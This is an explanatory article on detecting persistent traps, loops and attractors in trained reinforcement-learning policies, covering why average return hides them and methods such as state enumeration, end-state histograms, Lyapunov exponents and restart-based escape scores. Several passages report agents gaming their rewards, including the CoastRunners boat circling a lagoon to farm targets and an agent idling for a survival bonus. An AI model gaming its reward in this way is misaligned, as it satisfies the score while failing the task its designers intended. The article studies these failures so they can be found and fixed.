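# Detecting Persistent Traps in Learned Policies

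## What a persistent trap is and why the return can miss it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. At each step, the agent takes an action based on the current state of its environment, receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The state might be a piece's position on a grid, or the positions and speeds of all the joints of a simulated robot. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over one attempt at the task (an episode).

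The return comes in two versions. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write the one for open-ended tasks as

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, and the discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The other version stops the sum at a time limit T, the step at which the experimenter ends the episode and resets the environment. With a limit, the sum is finite even at γ = 1, though most practitioners still keep γ below 1.

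A persistent trap is an unwanted set of states, such as a loop, that a policy enters and never leaves, or leaves only after a time that is long for the task. People usually judge a finished policy by its average return over many episodes, but a policy can do well on that average and still have persistent traps.

### The closed loop

If training is over, the policy always picks the same action in the same state, and the environment involves no chance, then the current state determines the next one. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (Nasir and Zenati, 2025) treats the policy and environment together as a single system, s′ = f(s), where f(s) is the state that follows when the agent takes the policy's action in s. Engineers call this a closed loop. It is also a dynamical system, so terms from that field apply. An attractor is a state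 or set of states that the closed loop moves towards and then stays in. The basin of an attractor is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop ends up there.

An example with twelve cells is enough to show this. Each arrow below shows the policy's move in that cell, and the episode ends at the goal, G.

```
      1   2   3   4
A     →   →   →   G
B     ↑   ↑   ↑   ↑
C     →   ←   ←   ↑
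```

From B1 the agent goes up to A1, along the top row and into G, four moves in all. From C1 it moves right to C2, from C2 it moves left to C1, and so on for ever. C1 and C2 form an attractor. C3 lies outside the loop, but its arrow points at C2, so it belongs to the basin. The other eight cells lead to G. No wall surrounds the loop: a single move up from C1, C2 or C3 would put the agent on a path to the goal, and this policy never makes that move. (On a finite grid every path either reaches the goal or returns to a cell it has already visited and then repeats, so the map of arrows, which mathematicians call a functional graph, contains every trap there is.)

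If the policy or the environment is stochastic, f gives probabilities for the next state instead of a single next state, and an agent may eventually leave a loop by chance. The definition therefore also has to include traps that an agent can leave, but only after a long time.

### Three meanings of "trap"

*TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which learns a reward function from successful and failed demonstrations, strictly defines a trap state as a state other than a goal from which every possible action leads, with probability 1, to another trap state. The paper's example is a robot that has to push an object but knocks it off the table. The definition refers to itself, and even the empty set satisfies it, so it needs the added convention that the trap states are the largest set that fits. On a finite set of states, the trap states are then exactly those from which no policy could reach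 the goal.

The loop in the grid fails this test because moving up leads out of it. If we replace "every possible action" with "the action that the policy picks", C1 and C2 qualify, and so does C3, which leads into them. The object on the floor still qualifies, because if no action can leave a state, the policy cannot leave it either. The discussion below covers this wider class. The states with an exit that the policy fails to use are more interesting, because the policy is at fault and better training could fix it.

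Both kinds occur in simulated robots. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested learning algorithms on tasks that never reset. They give Hopper as an example of an unsuitable environment, because the robot cannot stand up once it has fallen. In HumanoidStandup, a humanoid lies on the ground and has to get up, and apart from some transient states it can get from any state to any other. Yet in the run they plotted, the height and orientation of its torso stayed close to one point for a long period. This is a borderline case because the agent was still learning, so its policy kept changing during that period.

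Policies can also get trapped after training is finished. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes robot policies that idle in certain states, and its remedy borrows from the way physicists and chemists use perturbations to escape unwanted attractors. Those policies learned from expert data instead of a reward, so bad reward design is not the only cause of traps. Nasir and Zenati examined a ready-made policy for LunarLander, a task where a craft must land on a pad. They found two strong attractors that pulled the craft from many starting positions into loops away from the pad. They varied only the craft's starting position and set its initial speeds and angle to zero. They do not report the policy's return, so readers cannot tell how good it would have looked on reward alone.

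For training, Li and colleagues loosen their definition and assume that the last state of every failed run is a trap state. This makes the data easy to label, but a run can also fail because time ran out one step short of the goal, and its last state is then not a trap in any useful sense.

The word "trap" is also used in the study of training itself. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses "self-confirming" traps, and *On the Sample Complexity and Metastability of Heavy-tailed Policy Search* (Bedi, Parayil and colleagues, 2021) derives exit times from local optima. In both papers, the learning process gets stuck among possible policies, rather than the agent getting stuck among the states of its task. The rest of this account does not cover that subject.

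### How a good return hides a trap

The simplest way is averaging. Let p be the probability that an episode starts in the basin of a trap. The mean return is then

(1 − p) × (mean return outside the basin) + p × (mean return inside it).

Suppose the grid agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal, with no discount, and is equally likely to start in any of the eleven cells other than G. Its mean return is 8/11, or about 0.73, which is low enough that anyone would investigate. If the basin held only one start in a thousand, the mean would be 0.999, and the trap could go unnoticed. Training optimizes the same mean, so a policy change that creates such a trap but raises the return from every other start by 0.2% counts as an improvement.

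In practice, test episodes rarely sample starting points evenly. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) note in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* that researchers often evaluate agents from one fixed starting point with a very small perturbation. If the grid agent always starts at B1, p is exactly zero and the mean return is 1, no matter how many test episodes are run.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) define three kinds of state in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. On-policy states are those the agent has more than a negligible chance of reaching when it follows its own policy from the usual starts. Off-policy states are those it could reach by acting differently, such as C1 when the start is B1. Unreachable states are valid states that no policy can reach from those starts. Testing from the usual start covers only on-policy states, and they consider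 good performance there the weakest form of generalisation. They trained an agent on a copy of the arcade game Amidar, where the player earns reward by travelling along line segments for the first time, and then started it with one segment already filled in. Its reward fell by an order of magnitude, even though the change put it at least as close to finishing the level as before.

Lan and colleagues measured the gap on simulated robots by letting a trained agent take over in the middle of a good run by another, independently trained agent. On the Humanoid robot, agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm, failed 3.9% of the time in ordinary testing and 81.6% of the time from states that other PPO agents had produced. The agents that had produced those states failed only 3.9% of the time when they continued from them, so the states themselves were sound. On the four-legged Ant, which is harder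 to topple, average failure rates stayed between about 2% and 10% for every pairing of algorithms. All these failures are falls that end the episode, not loops, so the figures show how much of the state space ordinary starts leave untested, not how many traps there are. Lan and colleagues also had to leave out the HalfCheetah robot because its simulator keeps running after a fall and gives no standard sign of failure, a difficulty that loops also pose.

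Even when the agent enters the trap during a test, the return may hardly change. If the reward is 1 per step outside the trap and 0 inside, and γ = 0.99, the value that Nasir and Zenati use in training, an agent that enters the trap after k steps loses a share γᵏ of its discounted return. This share is 37% for k = 100 and 0.7% for k = 500, so avoiding a trap 500 steps ahead adds very little to the return that training maximizes. Test scores often leave out the discount, but a time limit has a similar effect. With a limit of 1,000 steps, which is common for simulated walkers, entering the trap after 950 steps lowers the return by 5%, and entering after 1,000 doesn't lower it at all.

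Pardo and colleagues built an extreme case called the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. B has no exit, and each step there gives a reward of −1. With a limit of T steps, the best plan is to wait for T − 1 steps and jump on the last one. Every episode then has the highest possible return, even though it ends in a trap. If the episode ran for another hundred steps, its return would fall from 1 to −99.

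Something close to this happened on Hopper, where an agent that could observe the remaining time learned to throw itself forward at the end of the episode. This "photo finish" gains distance, but the robot would fall if the simulation continued. For tasks that are meant to continue, Pardo and colleagues propose treating the time limit as an interruption, so the learning algorithm adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed the last state. An agent trained this way, in episodes of only 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps. Short episodes therefore need not produce policies that collapse afterwards. But a score over 200 steps doesn't show whether the hopper would keep going or fall at step 201.

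Resets also free an agent that has got stuck. When Wan and colleagues removed resets from five robot tasks, none of the four algorithms they tested learned a reasonable policy for HumanoidStandup in most of its runs. When they added random resets, with a probability per step between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, the learned policies across the five tasks were, on the whole, significantly better. Escape from traps explains only part of this improvement. In Swimmer, the resets mainly kept an angle from drifting ever further from its starting value, which is a separate problem.

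In all these cases the trap gives zero or negative reward, and the return doesn't show the loss. A trap can also give positive reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports on an agent that learned CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which the score comes from hitting targets along the course rather than from progress towards the finish. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

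The learning worked correctly here. As DeepMind (2020) describes the case, the reward for hitting targets had changed the optimal policy to going in circles. A higher return is therefore, if anything, a sign of the trap. This means the word "unwanted" in the definition has to depend on something other than the reward. Circling in the lagoon scores well, and it is a trap only because people wanted the boat to finish the race. The reward in a trap can also be small. One of the agents in the experiments by Pardo and colleagues learned to actively stay in place and collect the small bonus for remaining alive.

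### Two policies with a mean of 90

Suppose policy A scores 90 in every run, while policy B scores 100 in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the tenth, where it gets stuck. Both have a mean return of 90, so the mean doesn't show that B sometimes gets stuck. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a robot that cooks the best breakfast ever made on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest has the same expected return as one that cooks a plainer breakfast every day.

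Variance tells A from B at once. It is 0 for A, and for B it is 0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 90² = 900, a standard deviation of 30. Flageat and colleagues want the spread to count in the score itself, and recommend a lower confidence bound,

LCB = mean − α × spread,

where the user picks α according to how much unreliability matters. With the standard deviation as the spread and α = 1, A keeps its 90 and B drops to 60.

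Such a bound can reverse a ranking. *Beyond Expected Return* gives an example using the Ant robot with noise added to its actions. SAC, a widely used learning algorithm, reached a mean return of 6,752, while evolution strategies, which searches by perturbing the policy's parameters, reached 4,349. At α = 2,000, the bounds were about −231,600 for SAC and 2,578 for evolution strategies.

However, Flageat and colleagues recommend measuring spread with the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the runs from their own median, rather than the standard deviation. The median of policy B's ten scores is 100. Nine runs score exactly that and one is 100 away, so the median distance is 0. The bound for B is therefore 90 for every α, the same as for A. The same happens with the breakfast robot if all its good breakfasts score alike. The interquartile range, their alternative, is also 0 for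 B, and would stay 0 until about a quarter of the runs fell into the trap.

They chose medians because a few outliers can badly distort an estimate from a small number of runs. That is a good reason when the outliers are noise, but here the outlier is what we need to detect. Comparisons between algorithms have the same weakness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarter of training runs before averaging. The interquartile mean of B's ten scores is 100, so B beats A by ten points.

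A success rate is cruder than the return but shows failures more clearly. If success means reaching the goal, A has a success rate of 100% because it always does so, and B has a rate of 90%. But the result depends on how success is defined. If it means a score of at least 95, A's success rate is 0%.

Flageat and colleagues also measure how much a policy's behaviour varies between runs, since runs with the same return can behave quite differently. This measure is again a median, this time of the distances between pairs of runs, so it can miss a stuck run even when the description of behaviour should reveal it, as the agent's final position in a maze should. Ten runs of B form 45 pairs, and only nine include the stuck run. If the free runs all finish at the goal, the other 36 distances are 0, so the median is again 0.

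Using the standard deviation throughout would fix this, but it still would not distinguish a trapped run from a slow one. Suppose the time limit is 1,000 steps and policy B comes in two versions. In one, the tenth run alternates between two cells forever. In the other, it takes a long detour and would have reached the goal at step 1,400. Both runs score 0, so the two lists of ten returns are identical, and so is every statistic computed from them, including the variance, lower confidence bound and success rate. Raising the limit to 2,000 steps would distinguish these two runs, but not a trapped run from one that needs 3,000 steps. Telling them apart requires knowing which state the run was in when time ran out and what the policy does from there. Nasir and Zenati examine this by restarting a policy from each suspected trap and recording the share of restarts that reach the goal, which they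 call the escape ratio.

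## Finding the states where a policy might get stuck

Before restarting a policy from suspected traps, a tester needs candidates, which are untested states or regions that might be traps. If the environment has few enough states to list, the tester can find every trap. In a robot's state space, which has many continuous dimensions, every method can miss traps, and most also turn up harmless candidates.

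### Listing every state

Suppose the environment has N states and both it and the policy are deterministic, so each state s is always followed by the same state f(s). Every path s, f(s), f(f(s)) and so on eventually enters a cycle, because its first N + 1 entries must include some state twice, and the states that followed the first visit also follow the second. The cycle can be a single state that leads to itself, as when an agent keeps walking into a wall.

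This gives a simple algorithm, with the goal treated as its own successor:

1. Pick a state without a label and follow the arrows, noting each state on the way.
2. If the path returns to a state from the same walk, the states from there on form a new cycle. Give the whole path a new label.
3. If the path runs into a state with a label from an earlier walk, copy that label to the whole path.
4. Repeat until every state has a label.

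Each state gets a label only once, so the work grows in proportion to N. In the twelve-cell grid of the previous section, a walk from C3 visits C2, C1 and then C2 again, which reveals a loop between C2 and C1, with C3 in its basin. The output is a complete list of cycles and their basins. Any cycle other than the goal's is certainly a trap, so a restart test is unnecessary.

The method fails if the listed "state" omits something that affects what happens next. For example, if the policy has a memory or a door opens on a timer, a second visit to the same cell may lead somewhere different from the first, so an apparent cycle doesn't prove that the policy is stuck.

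### Dash's grid policies

Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, applied this enumeration to learned policies. The agents had to reach any chosen cell of a grid from any other, with a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 at every other step. In the main setting, an open 8×8 grid with 16-step episodes, they used temporal-difference (TD) learning, which updates the value of a state from the estimated value of the next one. On the same grid, Dash also tried Monte Carlo learning, which uses the return of the whole episode, and a version of TD training that favoured goals at the edge. The other two conditions were a 12×12 grid and an 8×8 grid with walls and a narrow passage, both with 24-step episodes. Each of the five conditions had 20 agents that differed only in their random seed. Each agent has a separate map of arrows for each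 goal, which makes 7,760 graphs.

In the main setting, the agents succeeded on 44% of start–goal pairs on average, but individual agents ranged from 26% to 67%. To find out which goals fail without tracing every path, Dash defines the local goal support of a goal g:

LGS(g) = (number of neighbours s of g with f(s) = g) / (number of neighbours of g)

If the support is zero, no path from another cell can reach the goal g. The agent moves one cell at a time, so it can only enter g from a neighbour, and no neighbour's arrow points to g.

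The converse doesn't hold, because a policy can fail to reach a goal from some cells even when all the goal's neighbours lead into it. In the twelve-cell grid, both of the goal's neighbours, A3 and B4, lead into it, so its support is 1, but the policy never reaches it from three cells. Dash found 34 such cases among the interior goals of the main setting. All four neighbours led into each goal, but on average the goal was reachable within the time limit from only 59% of starts.

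Dash then used low support to predict failure, counting a goal as failed if fewer than a quarter of starts reached it in time. In the main setting, 92.1% of the goals with support of 0.5 or less failed (precision), and these made up 92.9% of all failures (recall). Flagging only goals with zero support raised precision to 100%, as the proof guarantees, but lowered recall to 17.1%.

These figures look less impressive in settings where most goals fail. Based on Dash's counts, about 52% of goals failed in the main setting and 78% on the 12×12 grid. Predicting failure for every goal on the larger grid would therefore be right 78% of the time, compared with 88% for the support rule.

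The policies were also small, and each trained for only 500 episodes, or about eight per goal on the 8×8 grid and three or four on the 12×12. Dash did not test the rule on policies that nearly always succeed, where the rule's precision could be much lower. In the main setting, the rule wrongly flagged about 9% of the goals that did not fail. If that rate and the recall stayed the same for a policy that fails on 1% of its goals, roughly nine out of ten flagged goals would be false alarms. The 9% rate might well fall with more training, since a policy that always takes the shortest path has full support at every goal.

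Low support shows that a goal is hard to reach, but not where the runs end up instead. To find out, Dash uses the full graph and classifies it as one of four types. A graph is goal-dominant if at least 75% of its cells lead to the goal, and competitor-dominated if one other attractor holds at least half the cells and more than the goal does. Any remaining graph is fragmented if 1 − Σp² is at least 0.3, where each p is one basin's share of the cells, and partial otherwise.

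| Setting | Competitor-dominated | Fragmented | Goal-dominant | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8, TD | 50.8% | 9.4% | 34.1% | 5.8% |
| 8×8, TD, edge goals favoured | 54.8% | 4.5% | 35.2% | 5.5% |
| 8×8, Monte Carlo | 46.4% | 42.3% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| 12×12, TD | 64.9% | 23.4% | 9.6% | 2.1% |
| 8×8 with narrow passage, TD | 36.7% | 49.3% | 11.0% | 3.0% |
| All graphs | 54.1% | 24.5% | 17.4% | 4.0% |

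The 12×12 grid has more goals and so supplies 37% of the graphs, which pulls the bottom row towards its results. A goal-dominant graph can still contain traps. The twelve-cell grid barely qualifies as goal-dominant, with nine cells leading to the goal, and only 60% of Dash's goal-dominant graphs had perfect success.

Dash's figures also show that almost all the failed runs were stuck rather than slow. Among the low-support goals of the main setting, the average success rate was 0.095, or about 6 of the 63 possible starts. The average goal basin, which includes the goal and every cell that eventually leads to it, was 0.109, or about 7 of 64 cells. So practically every start that would ever reach the goal did so within 16 steps.

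### Peaks in a histogram of end states

When there are too many states to list, the tester can sample. Nasir and Zenati run the policy from many random starts for a fixed number of steps, T, and count how many runs end in each small region. They take the local peaks of this histogram as candidates, excluding the goal region and any peak lower than a chosen fraction of the goal's peak.

A peak can also come from runs that are still on their way to the goal. The counts below are for the twelve-cell grid, with one run starting from each cell except the goal.

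```
      after 2 steps        after 4 steps
      1   2   3   4        1   2   3   4
A     0   1   2   5        0   0   0   8
B     0   0   0   0        0   0   0   0
C     2   1   0   0        2   1   0   0
```

After two steps, the highest counts outside the goal are at A3 and C1, with two runs each. A3 is one move from the goal and C1 is in the loop, but they look the same in the histogram. Two steps later, the runs at A3 have reached the goal, and only the runs in the loop remain outside it. In larger environments, runs also concentrate on the way to the goal wherever routes merge, such as at a doorway. Nasir and Zenati call such routes "highways". In one of their grid worlds, which has a U-shaped obstacle, the peaks outside the goal added up to 1.2 times the height of the goal's peak, although most of them were only highways. They found this by restarting the policy from the peaks,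 and their trap scores, which the next section explains, depend on these restarts.

A longer T removes many false peaks but, like a longer time limit, can't rule out a very slow run.

The histogram can also miss real traps, because a loop through many states spreads its runs across many cells. If 5% of runs end up going round a loop of 50 cells, each cell holds about 0.1% of the runs. A goal that collects 90% in one cell then has a peak 900 times as high, and almost any height threshold would discard the loop. Choosing what to plot is a further problem when the state space has more than two dimensions. LunarLander has eight state variables, and Nasir and Zenati plotted only the craft's position. A histogram of positions counts a craft hovering at some point together with one falling past that point at the cut-off.

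### Finite-time Lyapunov exponents

Another approach looks for the boundaries between basins, where two runs that start close together end far apart. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent, or FTLE, measures this separation. Let Φ(s) be the state that the closed loop reaches from s after T steps, and let J be the matrix of its derivatives, which describes how a small change in the start changes the end. Then

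σ(s) = (1/T) ln √λ,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ. The square root of λ is the largest factor by which a tiny displacement from s grows in T steps, so σ is its average exponential growth rate per step.

Φ has no known formula when the policy is a neural network, but J can be approximated by running the policy from s and from neighbours of s, each a small distance h away along one coordinate. Each column of J is approximately one neighbour's end state minus the end state from s, divided by h. The eigenvalue can then be computed from J with standard linear algebra.

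For cell B3 of the grid with T = 4, the calculation uses the neighbours to the right and below. B3 and B4 both end at the goal, so the first column is zero. C3 ends at C1, two rows down and three columns to the left of the goal, so λ = 2² + 3² = 13 and σ = (ln 13)/8 ≈ 0.32. The same calculation for every cell, leaving out neighbours beyond the edge, gives this picture:

```
      1      2      3      4
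A     0      0      0      G
B     0.32   0.26   0.32   0
C     0      0      0.32   0
```

(Where all the runs end in the same cell, λ is 0 and has no logarithm, and Nasir and Zenati's algorithm puts σ at 0.)

The high values form a ridge along the border of the basin. C1 and C2, the two cells of the loop, have a value of 0, the same as the cells that lead to the goal. An FTLE ridge therefore marks the edge of a basin but doesn't locate the trap. To find candidate traps, the tester has to run the policy from one or two points in each region that the ridges enclose and see which regions don't lead to the goal.

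Krishna, Brunton and Song (2023), in *Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, calculated these exponents for simulated vehicles in a current with two eddies. The current ran up to three times as fast as a vehicle could propel itself along either axis. One controller repeatedly replanned its route using a model of the current. Under this controller, two groups of vehicles that started close together on opposite sides of a ridge moved apart, while two other groups that started far apart inside the same enclosed region soon met. A second controller was a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Under this policy, a group that started on a ridge spread out widely, while a group beside it stayed together for longer.

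Krishna and colleagues also found ridges where the controller's chosen direction changed abruptly, and these don't always separate a trap from the goal. For example, if an agent passes an obstacle on the left from one start and on the right from the next, a ridge can appear between the two starts even when both routes lead to the goal. This kind of ridge disappears if T is long enough for both runs to reach the goal.

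Running the system backwards would instead show the structures that attract runs. This is rarely possible with a learned policy, because several states can lead to the same successor, so there is no unique state to go back to. Krishna and colleagues managed it for a periodic current, but their time window was much shorter than the time the vehicles needed to settle, so the attractor may not have shown up clearly.

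Low exponents are also useful in principle, because they limit how far nearby runs can separate, so one run could represent all the starts around it. In practice, the region this guarantee covers can be tiny. Nasir and Zenati calculated this region for a policy that balances a pendulum, where the largest exponent near the goal was about 0.72 over 20 steps. Two runs must start within 0.00000003 of each other to guarantee that they end within 0.05, so covering a state space this way would take too many runs to be feasible.

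### Recurrence in continuous spaces

In a continuous space, a run caught in a trap may never return to exactly the same state, but it keeps coming back close to where it has been. *Effortless estimation of basins of attraction* (Datseris and Wagemakers, 2021) turns this into an algorithm that needs only a rule for advancing the state by one step and a grid of cells over the region of interest.

The algorithm marks each cell that a run visits and counts consecutive steps into cells already marked. A step into a new cell resets the count. When the count reaches 100 (the default), the algorithm treats the run as having reached an attractor and continues it until the attractor's location is recorded. Later runs can stop much sooner because, by default, a few consecutive steps on a known attractor, or about ten in its basin, are enough to classify the starting point. A run that stays outside the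 grid for more than 20 steps counts as lost.

Unlike the histogram, this method needs no common cut-off time, because each run continues until it starts repeating itself. A run passing through a doorway keeps entering new cells, so it doesn't produce a false candidate. The method also handles long loops if the required count is high enough.

Most of the algorithm's problems come from the grid. If the cells are too large, two attractors can share a cell, and the algorithm merges them. In one three-dimensional test, Datseris and Wagemakers needed at least 100 cells per dimension to separate two neighbouring attractors. They also warn against time steps so short that a run spends several in one cell. A robot that moves slowly towards its goal could look stuck for this reason. *Basins of Attraction* (2025) suggests an irregular grid, with more detail where attractors lie close together, but choosing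 one requires some idea of where they are. According to *Global continuation as a complement to traditional continuation and bifurcation analysis* (2026), the cell size and the required number of recurrences are still not easy to choose well.

Labelling the whole space quickly becomes impossible as the number of dimensions grows. With 21 grid points in each of 10 dimensions, there are about 17 trillion cells, more than a desktop computer can store. Datseris and Wagemakers recommend random starts in that case, which give each basin's share of the space but not its shape. *Framework for global stability analysis of dynamical systems* (2023) compares the method with an alternative that reduces each run to a few features, such as its average speed, and groups similar runs. The alternative requires the tester to guess which features will distinguish the attractors and how much of the start of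 each run to discard.

Another family of methods replaces long runs with many short ones. *Morse Graphs* (Vieira, Granados and colleagues, 2022) divides the state space into cells and simulates a short run from each. It draws an arrow from each cell to every cell that a run starting there might reach. A cell can have several arrows, so the method looks for groups of cells in which each can reach all the others. A group with no arrows leading out is an attractor. Because the method doesn't simulate every point in a cell, it widens each predicted end point into a ball. The ball's size depends on how fast nearby runs can separate, so the dynamics must not have jumps.

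The number of cells again grows exponentially with the dimension. *MORALS* (2023) therefore trains a neural network to compress the state into a few variables and builds the graph in those variables. Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) do the same from video images in *V-MORALS*, so the tester doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state. They tested it on four simulated systems, including a humanoid that has to get up from the ground.

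The resulting basins don't guarantee where a run will end, although Aladin and colleagues describe them as a formal guarantee. If a cell has arrows towards two attractors, the graph shows only that a run might reach either. The arrows also come from a learned model of the dynamics, which can be wrong. And the graph includes only cells that contain training data and their immediate neighbours, so it will miss a trap that none of the recorded runs came near. The graph is a good source of candidate traps, but each one still needs to be tested with a restart in the real simulator.

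### Searching for trouble

Search-based testing, a technique from software engineering, looks for situations in which a policy fails instead of waiting for them to occur. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler and colleagues (2022) applied an early version for reinforcement learning to agents playing Super Mario Bros. A depth-first search tries actions and backtracks whenever Mario dies, until it finds a way through the level. The points on the successful route to which it had to backtrack are "boundary states", where a wrong move leads to certain death. The testers replay the route up to a boundary state, hand control to the agent for 40 steps and record whether it dies, repeating each test ten times.

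Agents that had trained for a long time still failed often. The agent with the most available actions died in about 38% of these tests, and the agent with the fewest died in 10%. Boundary states early in the level, which the agents had visited most during training, caused the fewest deaths. Starting slightly before or after a boundary state also exposed failures that the basic tests had missed.

However, this test can miss traps, because an agent passes if Mario is alive after 40 steps, even if it spends them running against a pipe. The boundary states are still good starting points, but the tester has to record whether the agent gets past them. Tappler and colleagues also use a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines sequences of actions and favours those that earn reward and visit new states. They use these sequences to put the agent in a wide variety of positions, then compare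 the agent's score from each position with the sequence's own score. An agent that gets stuck would do badly in this comparison.

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) argues that searching around boundary states may miss safety problems elsewhere in complex environments. *Gimitest* (2026), a later testing tool, has the broader aim of finding states or configurations from which the agent fails to solve its task, which includes getting stuck. Genetic algorithms and machine-learning models guide the search towards them.

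How well this works for traps depends on the score that guides the search. One possible score is the share of the last 100 steps that a run spent in places it had already visited. If runs near the trap linger or double back before they escape, this score can guide the search toward the trap. But if every run outside the basin goes straight to the goal, the score is the same everywhere outside the basin, and the search does no better than random sampling.

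### How many starts are enough

Random sampling has one great advantage, which is that its chance of missing a trap is easy to calculate. Suppose a basin holds a share b of the start distribution. A single random start misses it with probability 1 − b, so n independent starts all miss it with probability

(1 − b)ⁿ.

For a basin with 1% of the starts and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, so 300 starts miss the basin about 5% of the time. For small b, reducing the risk to 5% takes roughly 3/b starts, or about 3,000 for a basin of 0.1% and 3 million for a basin of one in a million. Tappler and colleagues use the same formula to decide how often their search should repeat an action with random results. If the rarest result has a probability of 0.1, 22 repetitions give a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

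A few random starts are usually enough to find a large trap. In Dash's competitor-dominated graphs, the biggest trap held 73% of the cells on average, and three random starts would miss a basin of that size only 2% of the time. Complete enumeration is mainly useful for finding small basins.

The formula assumes that any run that enters the trap gets noticed. If the histogram's threshold discards the peak, more starts won't help. They also won't help if b is 0, as it was for the grid agent that always started at B1.

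Rare basins therefore need a directed search, with starts near basin boundaries, at boundary states or wherever a guiding score is high. Such a search can find a one-in-a-million trap in far fewer than 3 million runs. But its starts don't follow the original distribution, so finding a trap this way doesn't show how often ordinary episodes would end there. Rare-event simulation can estimate that frequency, because it steers runs towards unusual states while keeping track of how likely they were.

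## Restarting the policy from each candidate

Nasir and Zenati restart the policy from each candidate to tell real traps from points it often passes through on the way to the goal. They combine the results into a score for the whole policy.

### From peaks to scores

The procedure starts from the histogram of end states. Let h(s) be the number of runs that ended in cell s.

1. Find the highest count in the goal region, h_goal. If it is 0, both scores below are infinite.
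2. Find every cell outside the goal region where h has a local peak.
3. Keep the peaks p with h(p) ≥ α · h_goal, where the tester chooses α between 0 and 1. These are the significant peaks.
4. Add up the heights of the significant peaks and divide by h_goal. The result is the aggregated spurious attractor strength, or ASAS ("spurious" here means "other than the goal").
5. From each significant peak, run the policy N times, for at most T_esc steps each time, and stop a run when it enters the goal region. The escape ratio E(p) is the share of the N runs that get there.
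6. Compute the persistence factor of each peak, ρ(p) = 1 − E(p).
7. Multiply each peak's height by its persistence factor, add up the products and divide by h_goal. The result is the temporally-aware version of the score, TASAS.

Suppose the goal's peak is 200 runs high, and there are two significant peaks elsewhere, of 120 and 40 runs. From the higher one, every restart reaches the goal, so E = 1 and ρ = 0. From the lower one, only a tenth do, so E = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9. Then

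ASAS = (120 + 40) / 200 = 0.80

TASAS = (120 × 0 + 40 × 0.9) / 200 = 0.18

The high peak was only a transient point, and it contributes nothing to TASAS. Nasir and Zenati regard an ASAS near 0 as ideal and one above 1 as a critical lack of robustness. They also take any TASAS above 0 to confirm that at least one real trap exists.

Neither score is the share of runs that get stuck. After four steps in the twelve-cell grid, eight runs are at the goal, two are in C1 and one is in C2. C2 is not a peak because its neighbour C1 has more runs, so if α is at most 0.25, both scores are 2/8 = 0.25, although three runs are stuck for every eight that succeed. The scores can also be too high when there are several goal cells. If the successful runs finish evenly spread over ten goal cells, h_goal is a tenth of their number, and both scores are at least ten times as high as with a single goal cell.

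### Results in three grid worlds

Nasir and Zenati first tested agents trained with DQN, which trains a neural network to estimate each action's value. In the tests, the agents always took the action with the highest estimate. The three grid worlds contained a simple wall, scattered blocks and a U-shaped obstacle across the obvious route to the goal. Each table cell gives ASAS, then TASAS.

| Training episodes | Simple wall | Scattered blocks | U-shaped obstacle |
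|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.1217 / 21.0317 | 515.8000 / 515.8000 | 82.5876 / 82.5876 |
| 50 | 0.4961 / 0.0577 | – | – |
| 150 | 0.7437 / 0.1519 | 0.8182 / 0.0501 | 1.2938 / 1.2938 |
| 750 | 0.7496 / 0.2028 | 0.7674 / 0.2244 | 1.9835 / 1.9835 |
| 1,200 | 0.4427 / 0.0544 | 0.8311 / 0.0550 | 1.2258 / 0.0727 |

The U-shaped world shows the value of restarts most clearly, because without them a tester would have rejected a policy that mostly works. After 1,200 episodes, its ASAS of 1.2258 indicates a critical lack of robustness. But most of the peaks are the highways described earlier, and the policy reached the goal when restarted from peaks that make up about 94% of the total peak height.

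Nasir and Zenati call these results a clear story of successful learning, but they don't discuss episode 750, where both scores are 1.9835. At that episode, no restart from any significant peak reached the goal, and both scores were worse than at episode 150. In the other two worlds, TASAS also rose before it fell. Each checkpoint has only one value and the training runs weren't repeated, so it's hard to know whether this pattern is typical or happened by chance in these agents.

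A third score in the paper, mean boundary repulsion, is the average FTLE over the free cells next to obstacles and is meant to measure how strongly the policy steers away from danger. In the U-shaped world it was 0.0911 at both episode 750 and episode 1,200, although the restart results changed between them. With scattered blocks, the untrained agent scored slightly higher than the fully trained one (0.0845 against 0.0807), so the score is also doubtful as a measure of learned safety.

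### One restart, run for long enough

The procedure uses N restarts from each peak, but in these grid worlds one is enough. The policy always picks the same action in a given cell, the environment is deterministic, and every restart from a peak begins in the same cell. All N runs are identical, so E can only be 0 or 1. The escape ratio of 0.1 in the worked example would require some source of variation, such as noise or slightly different starting states.

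The horizon, T_esc, does matter. Let M be the number of states outside the goal region. A run that has taken M steps without reaching the goal has made M + 1 visits to these states, counting the starting state, so it has visited at least one of them twice. It is therefore in a cycle and will never reach the goal.

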